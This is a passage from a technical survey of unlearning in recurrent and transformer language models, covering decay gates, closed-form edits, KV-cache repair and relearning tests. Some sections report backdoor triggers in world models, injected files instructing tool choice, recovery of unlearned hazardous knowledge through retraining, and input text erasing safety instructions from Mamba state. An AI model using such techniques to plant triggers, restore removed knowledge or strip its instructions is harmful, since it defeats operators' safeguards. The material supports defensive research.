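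A model that memorises first eventually learns to use its context, but this can take a very long time. For small α, the time is roughly proportional to 1/(α log(1/α)). With a decay factor of 0.9, increasing the distance from 50 to 100 tokens makes learning take about 100 times as long.

Tong and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models trained to retrieve values from lists of up to 512 pairs. Memorising the usual values would give about 43% accuracy. Models that started with fast decay stayed at that level throughout training, while those with slow decay reached perfect accuracy.

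Slow decay causes errors on long texts because irrelevant items build up in the state. In the simplified model without decay, the error rate is about 16% when the number of irrelevant items equals the dimension of each item's vector, and it approaches 50% as the list grows. In the retrieval experiment, models that started with faster decay did better on lists longer than those in training, if the relevant pairs came near the end.

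Tong and colleagues also tested Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters, pretrained on 300 billion tokens. They rescaled the decay rates, then fine-tuned the models to choose a software tool from a list in the prompt. Models with slower decay were moderately more accurate and less often called a tool that was not on the list. Slower decay during fine-tuning might therefore help a model follow a correction in its context. The old fact would probably still be in the weights, since rescaling changes only how fast the state fades. Tong and colleagues did not test whether the models had lost any earlier knowledge.

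## Unlearning training data in recurrent models

Researchers call the training data they want a model to unlearn the forget set, and the remaining data the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set takes a lot of compute, so researchers mostly adjust the trained weights instead and compare the result with a retrained model. A rank-one edit replaces one known fact, whereas a forget set may have affected the weights in ways nobody has identified.

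Recurrent models add another difficulty to unlearning, because the effect of a changed weight builds up along the text. The model applies the same weights at every token and starts each token from the state the previous one left.

### How a small change to the weights compounds

If an unlearning method lowers a forget gate from 0.99 to 0.98 at every token, the unit keeps 98% of its content instead of 99% after one token, and 13% instead of 37% after 100 tokens. In an LSTM, lowering the gate's bias from about 4.6 to 3.9 is enough to cause this, and the change affects every text the model reads.

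The gradient shows which content suffers most. With a constant forget gate f, the share of a write that remains after k tokens is fᵏ, and its derivative with respect to f is kfᵏ⁻¹. With f = 0.99, the derivative is 1 after one token, 9.1 after 10 and 37 after 100. By 1,000 tokens it has dropped to 0.04, because almost nothing of the write is left to lose. A write gate scales the same content only once, so its derivative after 100 tokens is just 0.37. (The sigmoid partly offsets the difference, since its slope is only about 0.01 when the forget gate is near 0.99.)

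*State-Space Unlearning for Non-Stationary Bias in Land Surface Forecasting* (Pal, 2026) derives a gradient of this kind for Mamba's transition. When the transition only scales each number in the state, the sum in Pal's formula reduces to the same kfᵏ⁻¹. The formula uses one fixed transition for the whole sequence, but Mamba computes new decay factors at every step.

Errors also build up when a model reads its own predictions. He and Zhang (2026), in *ADE*, bound the difference between an edited model and a correct one after H steps by

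Lᴴd₀ + ε(1 + L + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

Here d₀ is the initial difference, ε is the most that one step of the edited model can add to it, and L is the largest factor by which a step can multiply an existing difference. With d₀ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is 0.18 if L is 0.95, 0.5 if L is 1, and 2.1 if L is 1.05. An unlearned model can therefore pass a test of single predictions and still make large errors over a long sequence.

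### Removing a false signal from a Mamba forecaster

Pal's model has six Mamba blocks and 47.3 million parameters. It uses satellite and weather records to forecast quantities such as vegetation cover and land temperature. If an unrecorded irrigation project makes dry land greener for two years, the model may learn the false signal and keep predicting greener land after the project ends. The forget set is the data from those two years.

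The method has three steps:

1. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much a piece of training data affected the weights, to score every time step by its effect on Mamba's state matrices. It selects the steps with the highest scores, about 5% of the total.
2. It changes the weights to increase the prediction error on the selected steps and reduce it on clean data. A penalty keeps the results smooth across neighbouring areas of the map.
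3. It halves any update that would move the model's predictions too far from the original ones.

The method uses the state matrices only to choose the time steps. It then updates all the model's weights, including those that produce the step size Δ, so the results give little evidence about memory gates in particular.

Pal inserted artificial events into three datasets. In the vegetation data, the event raised greenness at 500 dry locations for 24 months. The table gives the share of the resulting extra error that each method removed at those locations, where 100% would match a retrained model, and the increase in error on clean data relative to retraining:

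| Method | Extra error removed | Increase in error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Pal's method | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| Same, without selecting time steps | 69.4% | 8.2% |
| Same, without the limit on predictions | 83.1% | 21.7% |
| Gradient reversal | 74.1% | 15.8% |
| SalUn (changes only the most affected weights) | 81.4% | 4.3% |
| SEMU (changes weights only in a few directions) | 81.7% | 3.8% |

Selecting time steps clearly improved Pal's method, but SalUn and SEMU did almost as well without using the recurrence. Their scores differ from those of Pal's method by less than its standard deviation across training runs (1.0 point), and on crop data SEMU scored slightly higher, with 77.9% against 77.3%.

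On the temperature data, Pal's method removed 85.9% of the extra error and took 5.6 GPU-hours, compared with 47.3 for retraining. An attack that tests whether particular data were in the training set scored 0.84 on the original model, 0.53 after unlearning and 0.51 on the retrained model, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Pal also tested the method on a real event, a faulty satellite calibration that lasted from November 2010 to March 2012. The method removed 79.3% of the extra error there, even though software had to estimate the dates and the affected area.

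Repeated unlearning requests degrade the model. After three separate requests, its error on clean data was 5.0% above that of a retrained model, and Pal recommends full retraining after about five.

### A bound that is too loose to use

Pal also derives an upper limit on the error that remains after unlearning. One part of it, the cost of the unlearning itself, is proportional to

Lδ / (1 − ρ)

where L measures how sensitive the model is to its input, δ is the permitted change in predictions and ρ is the largest decay factor. The compounding enters through 1/(1 − ρ), which is the sum 1 + ρ + ρ² + … and therefore adds up an effect that each step carries forward.

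With the measured values (L = 18.3, δ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.91), the bound is about 10.2 kelvin. Unlearning actually increased the error by 0.05 kelvin, about 200 times less, and the unlearned model's total error was only 1.24 kelvin. Pal calls the figure "a vacuous bound in isolation". The bound would be even looser for language models. A decay factor of 0.99 would raise it to about 92 kelvin if nothing else changed, and some heads in Mamba-2 decay far more slowly than that.

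Another part of the bound correctly predicts that unlearning leaves more bias behind when events last longer, but it underestimates the increase. With ρ = 0.91, the leftover share should grow by 8% when an event lasts 36 months instead of 24. In the experiment, it grew by 61%, from 17.9% to 28.8%.

Pal came closest to testing memory gates by rescaling Δ during unlearning so that the decay factor ρ could not exceed 0.95. The method removed 81.8% of the extra error with this limit and 82.1% without it. The limit may rarely have taken effect, since the largest decay factor Pal reports is 0.91.

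### Closed-form edits to a world model

A world model predicts how an environment will respond to actions, so a planner can test plans without carrying them out. He and Zhang trained Dreamer, a family of world models built around a GRU, on a million steps of clean data from each of three simulated robots. They then added data for the model to unlearn. Two additions were backdoors, in which a rare trigger made the model predict reversed movement or a false reward of 100. The other two were 100,000 steps recorded with a tenth of the normal friction or with twice the normal body mass.

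A bad step in a recording also affects the hidden states at later steps, much as a deleted record affects later writes to the state. He and Zhang therefore include every later step in the forget set, up to the end of the episode or a reset. Pal assumes the influence fades quickly and, with a decay factor of 0.84, expects it to reach only about 2.6 time steps beyond each end of an event.

Their method, Analytical Dynamics Excision (ADE), calculates the new weights directly, without gradient training:

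1. During the original training, the developer saves running totals for each layer that may need editing, including the sum of its inputs and the sum of their products.
2. When a request arrives, ADE runs the model on the forget set, computes the same totals and subtracts them. The remainder describes the retained data, which nobody needs to read again.
3. It edits the layer that feeds the GRU, mainly by removing the response to directions that the forget set uses and the retained data do not.
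4. It reruns the forget set through the edited model before it edits the next part, because each edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive. In this way it works through the layers that interpret observations, the GRU's recurrent matrix and the first layer of the decoder.
5. It refits the layers that predict the next state and the reward, using regression.

The edit to the recurrent matrix W replaces it with W(I − Q), which weakens its response to at most three directions in the hidden state. Leaving out small constants that stabilise the calculation, the reduction along one direction is

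Q = e / (2r + e)

In this formula, r is the variance of the hidden state along that direction in the retained data, and e is the amount by which the variance in the forget set exceeds a threshold. For a hidden state of 200 numbers, the threshold is 100r. If r is 1 and the forget set has a variance of 108, then e is 8 and Q is 0.8, so the matrix keeps a fifth of its response. The same reduction applies at every step, including steps unrelated to the forget set.

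In a standard GRU, this matrix feeds both memory gates and the candidate for new content. ADE weakens all three together, so it never changes the memory gates alone. It also doesn't clear the hidden state. A GRU carries part of its old state forward by multiplying it by a gate value, and that path bypasses the matrix. It follows from the equations that unwanted content can remain in the state, even though the gates and the candidate respond to it less.

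### What the recurrent edit contributed

He and Zhang tested the recurrent edit by leaving it out for one of the robots, Hopper. For the friction and mass data, they used an index that compares prediction errors in the altered and normal environments. The index is 0 if the model predicts both equally well and positive if it predicts the normal one better.

| Model | Reversed movement after trigger | Friction index | Mass index |
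|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100% | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| ADE without the recurrent edit | 0% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Full ADE | 0% | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0% | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The recurrent edit was unnecessary for the backdoor, because ADE can block the trigger where it enters the GRU. The edit mattered much more for altered physics, which affects whole recordings and uses the same directions as normal movement. But the evidence for altered physics is mixed, because 50-step predictions on the friction data were more accurate without the recurrent edit (an error of 0.089, compared with 0.124 with the edit).

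Four of the seven competing methods also removed the reversed movement completely for both Hopper and HalfCheetah, another robot. ADE's main advantage was that planning still worked afterward. On HalfCheetah, the model's ranking of possible plans correlated at 0.61 with the true ranking, compared with 0.52 for the best competitor and 0.67 for the retrained model. He and Zhang tuned each competitor on every task but used one setting for ADE throughout. ADE took 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 17.8 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.4 for a simpler closed-form method.

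The Hopper backdoor also shows how errors compound. On single predictions, ADE and negative preference optimisation, a gradient method, ended up about equally far from the retrained model (0.59 and 0.58). When the models predicted 50 steps ahead from ordinary starting points, the gradient method's error was 0.64 and ADE's was 0.20. These are averages of three runs that varied widely.

On the same task, ADE's planning correlation was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the retrained model. The higher correlation is better for the robot, but it still means that unlearning did not match the retrained model's performance.

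He and Zhang also applied ADE to a newer Dreamer model in a single run. ADE removed both backdoors but left the 50-step error on the altered-mass data unchanged at 0.43.

### Earlier work on LSTMs

Research on unlearning in LSTMs began with the more practical problem of correcting an anomaly detector after an analyst finds a missed attack or a false alarm. Such a detector learns what normal activity looks like and raises an alarm when it assigns an event a low probability. *Lifelong Anomaly Detection Through Unlearning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to make these corrections. To correct a missed attack, the detector has to lower the event's probability p, but the usual loss, −log p, grows without limit as p approaches zero. An update that keeps increasing the loss can therefore ruin everything else the detector has learned. The goal was to correct the detector's outputs,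 a weaker standard than matching a model trained without the event.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced Forsaken in *Learn to Forget*. They describe the method as masking neurons, but in practice it repeatedly adjusts the model's weights until the model's predictions on the forget set resemble its predictions on data it has never seen. A penalty discourages changes to weights that matter for other training data.

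Liu and colleagues tested their unlearning method, Forsaken, mainly on image and text classifiers, none of them recurrent. Their one recurrent test used a two-layer LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank with 100 artificial secret sequences added. They measured exposure, which compares the probability of a secret with that of similar sequences. An exposure of 10 means that only about one in 1,000 alternatives is more probable than the secret. Exposure fell as unlearning progressed, but they show this only in a graph. Forsaken changed the LSTM's weights without singling out the gates, so the experiment does not show what the gates contributed.

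The classifier results show a problem with how Liu and colleagues measure success. Their forgetting rate is the share of remembered examples that an attack no longer identifies as training data. On a set of film reviews, Forsaken scored 94.0%, while a model retrained without the examples scored 84.8%. The attack can still identify some examples after retraining because they resemble the rest of the training data, so a forgetting rate higher than the retrained model's may mean the method removed too much.

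### An experiment on gate weights alone

Pal, He and Zhang, and Liu and colleagues all changed gate weights together with other weights, so their results can't show whether an engineer could unlearn data by changing only the gates, or whether leaving them unchanged would be better.

A direct test would start with a recurrent language model trained on facts about invented people, some of them in the forget set and the others in the retain set. A second model, trained without the forget set, would serve as the reference. The researchers would then apply the same unlearning method to four selections of weights:

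- only the weights that produce memory gates, such as those that set Δ in Mamba
- all weights
- all weights except those that produce memory gates
- an equal number of other weights, chosen at random, to check whether any small selection would do

They would stop each run at the same level of forgetting and compare what else had changed. Because of compounding, they would need to test on texts of several lengths, from perhaps 100 tokens to many thousands. They would also need to check whether the model could still recall records from its current context, since a change to the gates may weaken that ability without affecting the retained facts.

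The equations suggest that changing only the gates would mostly hide the facts. The matrices that produce keys, values and outputs would stay the same, so restoring the old gates could make any part of a fact they hold readable again. Brief further training might do the same, as it sometimes does in transformers. A test would have to include a hybrid as well as a purely recurrent model, because the hybrid's attention layers might still supply the fact.

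## How transformer methods compare on specificity, side effects and robustness

Removing a sentence's entries from a transformer's KV cache leaves the sentence's influence in the entries for later tokens. Removing that influence exactly requires replaying those tokens, as in a recurrent model. A transformer needs no saved checkpoint for this, since the entries from before the sentence are still valid. But each replayed token attends to all earlier ones, so the time per token grows with the length of the text, while a recurrent layer takes the same time for each token.

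Researchers have therefore looked for more efficient ways to repair a cache. They have also tested whether facts removed from the weights stay removed, much more thoroughly in transformers than in recurrent models.

### Replacing only the deleted entries

*KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cache entries of the deleted passage and leaves the rest of the cache unchanged. The new entries are meant to offset the passage's influence on later entries and do not represent any text. A small adapter, with about 0.6% as many weights as the model, computes the new entries from the deleted passage and the cache before it, without using the later text.

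To train the adapter, the researchers first let the unmodified model answer a question u from a context that never contained the passage. If that answer consists of the tokens a₁ to a_N, they adjust the adapter to minimise

−Σ log p(aₜ | edited cache, u, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

The loss is low when the model would give the same answer from the edited cache as from a context where the information was never stored. The caches themselves don't have to match. Training used 80,000 examples built from Wikipedia and about 11,500 from the tasks of interest.

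In the main test of KVEraser, a long text gives two different numbers for the same key. The operator erases the earlier number, and the model must return only the later one. KVEraser was nearly perfect with the transformer Qwen3-8B on texts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. This is a harder test of specificity than Ramesh's comparison on Kimi Linear, where the retained records all came before the deleted one. Here the retained number came after the deleted one, so the model computed its cache entries while the deleted number was still visible.

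Removing the passage's entries and closing the gap gave only 0% to 3% correct answers on another transformer, Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, this method often returned the right number along with others that were neither the retained nor the deleted number. It therefore damaged recall more than it leaked the deleted record.

KVEraser is faster than full recomputation because it processes less text. If 1,000 tokens precede a deleted passage of 100 tokens and 30,000 follow it, recomputing the later text takes about 480 million query-key comparisons per attention head, while computing the replacement entries takes about 105,000. The measured speedup is smaller because total time also includes reading the question and writing the answer. Between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, KVEraser's total time rose by 29.6%, while that of full recomputation rose 17.6-fold.

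Li and colleagues also inserted misleading passages into documents from three question-answering datasets that they had not used for training. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the passage, then erased the passage in different ways:

| Method | Wrong answers, of 822 | Wrong answers based on the erased passage |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the passage | 625 | 388 |
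| Removing its entries and closing the gap | 329 | 168 |
| Also recomputing the next 15% of the text | 165 | 60 |
| KVEraser | 94 | 46 |

Full recomputation was more accurate but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long as KVEraser. In another 100 cases, the erased passage was a file with malicious instructions to choose a particular software tool. KVEraser failed in 14 of them, and each time the model chose the tool named in the erased file.

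The method requires the operator to have already found the passage, and Li and colleagues tested only one continuous passage at a time. Exact-match scores can't show whether someone could detect the deletion from probabilities, as the candidate-scoring adversary did in Kimi Linear. The deletion may be detectable this way, because the adapter computes the replacement entries from the deleted text and they may still carry information about it.

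### Recomputing a small part of the later text

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, remove the deleted entries from the cache, correct the positions of the later ones and recompute a fixed share of them, all without training an adapter. Once the next question arrives, their method, Semantic-Unit Refresh (SUR), scores each later token by its similarity to the words in that question. It then groups the tokens into sentences and paragraphs, ranks these by their highest-scoring tokens and recomputes them in that order until it reaches that fixed share.

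Recomputing 2% of the later text let five transformers answer between 89.6% and 100% of 96 two-number test cases correctly. Accuracy depended heavily on how the recomputed tokens were grouped. With the same scores and 2% budget, Qwen3-8B reached 7.3% when Yu and colleagues recomputed the highest-scoring tokens individually, 75.0% when they recomputed the best single stretch of text, and 89.6% when they used SUR.

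They also tested two models on 1,200 cases each from ordinary question-answering datasets. With a budget of 5%, accuracy was within 0.1 percentage points of what rebuilding the whole prompt gave, and answers arrived 1.16 to 1.43 times as fast.

A recomputed token can still attend to earlier entries that the method has not refreshed. Yu and colleagues warn that a repaired cache may retain deleted information and that their method gives no privacy guarantee. SUR selects which entries to refresh based on the next question, so a different question could also draw on entries it did not refresh.

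These results need not contradict the poor showing of partial replay in Kimi Linear, where reprocessing half of the later text still left 56% of the difference from the never-stored state. Ramesh measured the distance between states, while Yu and colleagues measured answers, and a model can answer correctly from a state or cache that differs a lot from the reference. The two designs also allow different repairs, because an operator can replace the cache entries of a few scattered sentences, whereas a recurrent layer has already merged those sentences into one array.

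In a hybrid model, KVEraser and SUR would leave the recurrent states unchanged. Both groups worked with pure transformers.

### A forget gate inside attention

A transformer can also have a forget gate of its own. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, compute a gate f between 0 and 1 for each token and use it to reduce the attention that later tokens pay to everything before it. The output at token i is

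oᵢ = Σ Fᵢⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ / Σ Fᵢⱼ exp(qᵢ·kⱼ), with Fᵢⱼ = fⱼ₊₁fⱼ₊₂⋯fᵢ

where both sums run over all tokens j up to i. F is the same running product of decay factors that shrinks an old write in Mamba-2. In the Forgetting Transformer, it changes only how strongly the model reads an entry and leaves the stored key and value intact.

A good match between query and key can therefore outweigh the decay. Suppose F is 0.1 for an old entry and 1 for a new one. If the query matches both equally well, the old entry gets 9% of the attention. If the old entry's match score is higher by 4.6, it gets 91%, because its weight is multiplied by exp(4.6), which is about 100.

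The gate is no more selective than decay in a recurrent model. A value of 0 at one token blocks access to all earlier tokens in that attention head. Lowering the gate just after a record weakens the record and everything before it, and no later gate can restore the earlier text because gates cannot exceed 1. The blocked entries remain in the cache and become readable again if an operator restores the original gate values. Masking a single record's entries is a more precise way to hide it.

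Lin and colleagues designed the Forgetting Transformer to improve language modelling and did not test deletion. They trained models with 760 million parameters on the same 48 billion tokens, in sequences of 16,384 tokens. Within that length, the Forgetting Transformer retrieved a hidden sentence almost perfectly, while the recurrent models Mamba-2, DeltaNet and HGRN2 did poorly. Its predictions kept improving as more text became available, whereas the recurrent models' predictions improved little after about 5,000 tokens and not at all after 10,000. Mamba-2 and HGRN2 also have forget gates, so the difference is more likely due to their fixed-size state than to forgetting itself.

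### Changing attention and write gates together

In a hybrid model, an operator may want to weaken the same text in both the attention and recurrent layers. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, did this to stop models from giving in to users who assert a wrong answer. They also wanted the models to pay more attention to a supplied passage, even when it contradicts what the model learned in training.

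An extra call to the same model first quotes the user's claim and the relevant parts of the passage. While the model then reads the prompt, the method reduces the attention weights of the claim by a factor α and increases those of the passage. In Gated DeltaNet layers, it changes the write gate β:

for the claim: β′ = αβ

for the passage: β′ = β + ρ(1 − β)

If β is 0.4, an α of 0.3 lowers it to 0.12 and a ρ of 0.5 raises it to 0.7. In these layers β also sets how much of the old content at its key a token removes, so raising β to strengthen a passage can erase more of what the layer had stored at those keys.

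On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, the share of answers that followed the user's wrong claim fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, and the share that followed a contradicting passage rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to the same number of random tokens gave 30.2% and 42.0%, both worse than no intervention. Suppressing the claim completely (α = 0) reduced wrong claims in the answers to 1.9%. But when the user's claim was correct, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.9%.

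Most of this can't be credited to the write gates, because the same α also acts on attention. He and colleagues also varied ρ while keeping the attention settings fixed. When the prompt contained only a contradicting passage, raising ρ from 0 to 1 increased the share of answers that followed it from 59.3% to 67.6%. When the user also made a competing claim, the share fell from 59.9% to 58.2% at a ρ of 0.5, then rose to 62.6% at 1. Write gates therefore seem to have a modest and somewhat uneven effect of their own.

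The full method worked about as well on a pure transformer. The score used by He and colleagues is the share of answers that follow the passage minus the share that follow the user. It rose by 28 points on Qwen3.5-9B and by 30.5 points on Qwen2.5-14B, which has only attention layers. The experiment measured influence on answers and did not check what remained of a suppressed claim in the state.

### Editing facts into refusals

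Knowledge in the weights requires different methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, turn fact editors such as ROME into unlearning methods by making the new answer a refusal such as "I don't know".

They tested five editors. ROME and MEMIT change selected weight matrices directly. AlphaEdit does the same but restricts each change to directions that should not affect other knowledge. GRACE stores corrections in a separate codebook and WISE stores them in a second set of weights, so both leave the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they also tested ordinary unlearning methods such as gradient difference, which raises the training loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.

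The table shows results for Llama-2-7B after attempts to make it unlearn 40 facts from its original training. The score measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, so it should be low for the forget set and high for the retain set. Before unlearning, the score was 0.82.

| Method | Forget set | Forget set, rephrased questions | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
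| MEMIT | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

ROME and MEMIT appear to forget everything only because 40 separate edits ruined the model. GRACE protected the facts meant to be retained but barely removed the ones meant to be forgotten. AlphaEdit best balanced forgetting and retention. Among the methods that left the model usable, its forgetting also held up best under rephrasing.

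ROME and MEMIT did much better when Li and colleagues joined several questions into one and inserted a single refusal for the group. With 80 facts in groups of five, the two editors nearly matched AlphaEdit and slightly outperformed gradient difference. Grouping works because the same refusal can answer many questions, so it wouldn't help an operator who wants to insert 80 different corrections.

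AlphaEdit's advantage did not extend to knowledge from later fine-tuning. On invented sales and employment contracts, AlphaEdit scored 0.25 on the retain set, while gradient difference scored 0.80. Both models had scored 1.0 before unlearning.

ROME can insert facts into Mamba about as well as into the transformer Pythia. No one has yet tested whether editing Mamba to give refusals instead of new facts would work as well, or whether many such edits would ruin the model.

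### Blurring attention to make a model forget

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, start from the idea that recalling a fact requires attention to a few particular tokens. They copy the model and divide the copy's attention scores by a temperature τ greater than 1. Two tokens with scores of 3 and 0 normally receive 95% and 5% of the attention, but 79% and 21% when τ is 2.3.

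This blurring makes the copy much worse at predicting names, dates and other factual words, but affects grammatical words less. The original model then learns to imitate the copy's predictions on the forget set, while an additional loss preserves its behaviour on the retain set. The trained model uses ordinary attention, and the change is in its weights.

On a benchmark that required removing 10% of a set of invented authors, the method raised the forgetting score from 3.2 to 78.7 out of 100, while the score for everything else fell only from 75.9 to 73.8. Many competing methods did much more damage or left the model producing gibberish in response to questions about the removed authors.

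The method looks less favourable when compared with retraining. On news articles, it cut the share of text that the model could reproduce word for word from 57.9% to 8.8%. This removed too much, since a model retrained without those articles could still reproduce 20.2%. The model's score on questions about their contents fell from 64.4% to 46.8%, but the retrained model scored 32.8%, so too much of the knowledge remained.

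Unlearning facts about a group of real people also lowered the model's accuracy on a school mathematics test from 75.5% to 68.8%, and its average on four general benchmarks from 58.0% to 54.2%.

Memory gates could serve a similar purpose in a recurrent model to softmax temperature, which it lacks. Researchers could make a copy of the model with weaker writes or faster decay, then train the original to imitate the copy on the forget set. This would use the gates to teach the model what to forget without permanently changing them. The idea is untested, and the copy might lose grammar along with facts.

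### Knowledge that returns after further training

After unlearning, a model may still contain the knowledge in a form that its normal answers do not reveal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, distinguish methods meant to remove knowledge from those meant to suppress it, such as training a model to refuse. They also review evidence that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression in practice.

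Further training is one way to check whether unlearning removed information or only suppressed it. If a model regains everything after seeing the forget set again, it may have learned it anew. A more informative test unlearns the whole forget set, retrains the model on one part and tests it on the rest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses this design and cites an earlier evaluation by Deeb and Roger, in which leading unlearning methods allowed more than 88% recovery.

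A model can recover unlearned knowledge with very little training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) describes an attack on a seven-billion-parameter transformer after three unlearning methods. The model regained nearly all of its performance on a test of hazardous biological knowledge after 200 training steps. Reapplying the unlearning update lowered performance again, which helps a company that controls the model but not one that has published the weights.

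Training an unlearned model on new data can bring back forgotten answers even if the data doesn't contain the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that questions about other people or things can do this if they have the same sentence structure as the forgotten questions. Texts about the same people or things in a different format did not have this effect. A harmless update could therefore undo a model's unlearning by accident.

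Some methods resist relearning better than others. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods lowered accuracy on the forget set to below 40% (guessing gives 35%). After one pass of training on similar but different data, accuracy rose above 45% with most of them, and after five passes it was around 50%. The paper's own method, which projects the unwanted content out of the model's internal representations, kept accuracy below 40%.

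*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports stronger results for a method called JensUn, which are good evidence that unlearned knowledge is not always easy to recover. Accuracy on the forget set remained at 3% after further training on either unrelated data or the retain set. In a harder test on topics left out of the new training data, accuracy was 5% after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

*BLADE* (2026) had the best overall score in a comparison of eight unlearning methods, but its unlearning and that of the runner-up, PDU, degraded after one pass of retraining on the forget set. Because this attack retrains the model on the same facts it is later tested on, some of the recovery may be new learning.

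Anyone who unlearns data in a recurrent model should run the same tests, especially after a change to the gate weights alone.

### Comparing the methods

Few of these results can be compared directly. The starred results in the table come from Ramesh's tests of state edits, replay and masking on the same model, Kimi Linear. The unstarred results come from different models and tasks, so their numbers are not comparable down a column.

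| Method | Specificity | Side effects | Robustness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate changes | No direct evidence on other records | Accuracy with correct user claims down 4.4 points at full suppression (attention changed too) | No direct evidence | One extra model call to find the tokens |
| State edits | All 120 retained answers correct* | Models often repeat a replaced word instead of reasoning from it | Receipt transport alone: all 40 codes returned, AUC 1.000* | Receipt transport: 9.4 ms and 481 KiB per later token* |
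| Replay | All 120 retained answers correct* | None on two unrelated passages* | AUC 0.500, same as never stored* | 1.32 ms per later token and a 41.4 MiB checkpoint* |
| Cache edits | Masking: all 120 retained answers correct*. KVEraser: retained number nearly always correct | KVEraser: no direct evidence on unrelated text | Masking: AUC 0.740*. KVEraser and SUR: no direct evidence on detection | KVEraser: time up 29.6% from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, compared with 17.6-fold for recomputation |
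| Weight edits | AlphaEdit: 0.69 on retained facts, compared with 0.82 before | Attention smoothing: average of four benchmarks down 3.8 points | Knowledge often returns after further training; no direct evidence for recurrent language models | No comparable timings |

The starred results favour replay, but they are weak evidence about specificity because every method passed the same easy test. A better comparison would apply gate changes, replay and a learned cache edit to the same hybrid model, with retained records placed after the deleted one, as in the two-number test.

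Comparisons between recurrent models and transformers are just as scarce. One matched comparison, which applied ROME edits to Mamba and Pythia, suggests that the edits are similarly specific in both. Lin and colleagues also compared closely matched models, but they studied retention instead of removal.

Wang and Reid also tried guarded steering on Pythia, where it succeeded in 298 of 399 trials (75%). On Mamba-1, which is about the same size, it succeeded in 93% of trials even when they edited only the residual stream. The comparison is approximate because the trials differed between models, but it suggests that Mamba is at least as easy to steer. This is useful to an operator but could also make unwanted changes easier.

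Input text alone can also change a recurrent model's memory, without access to the model's internals. In tests, such text could make Mamba-based models lose earlier context that pure transformers kept. Operators who rely on a recurrent state to carry a correction or safety instruction through a long conversation therefore need to check that the state still holds it.
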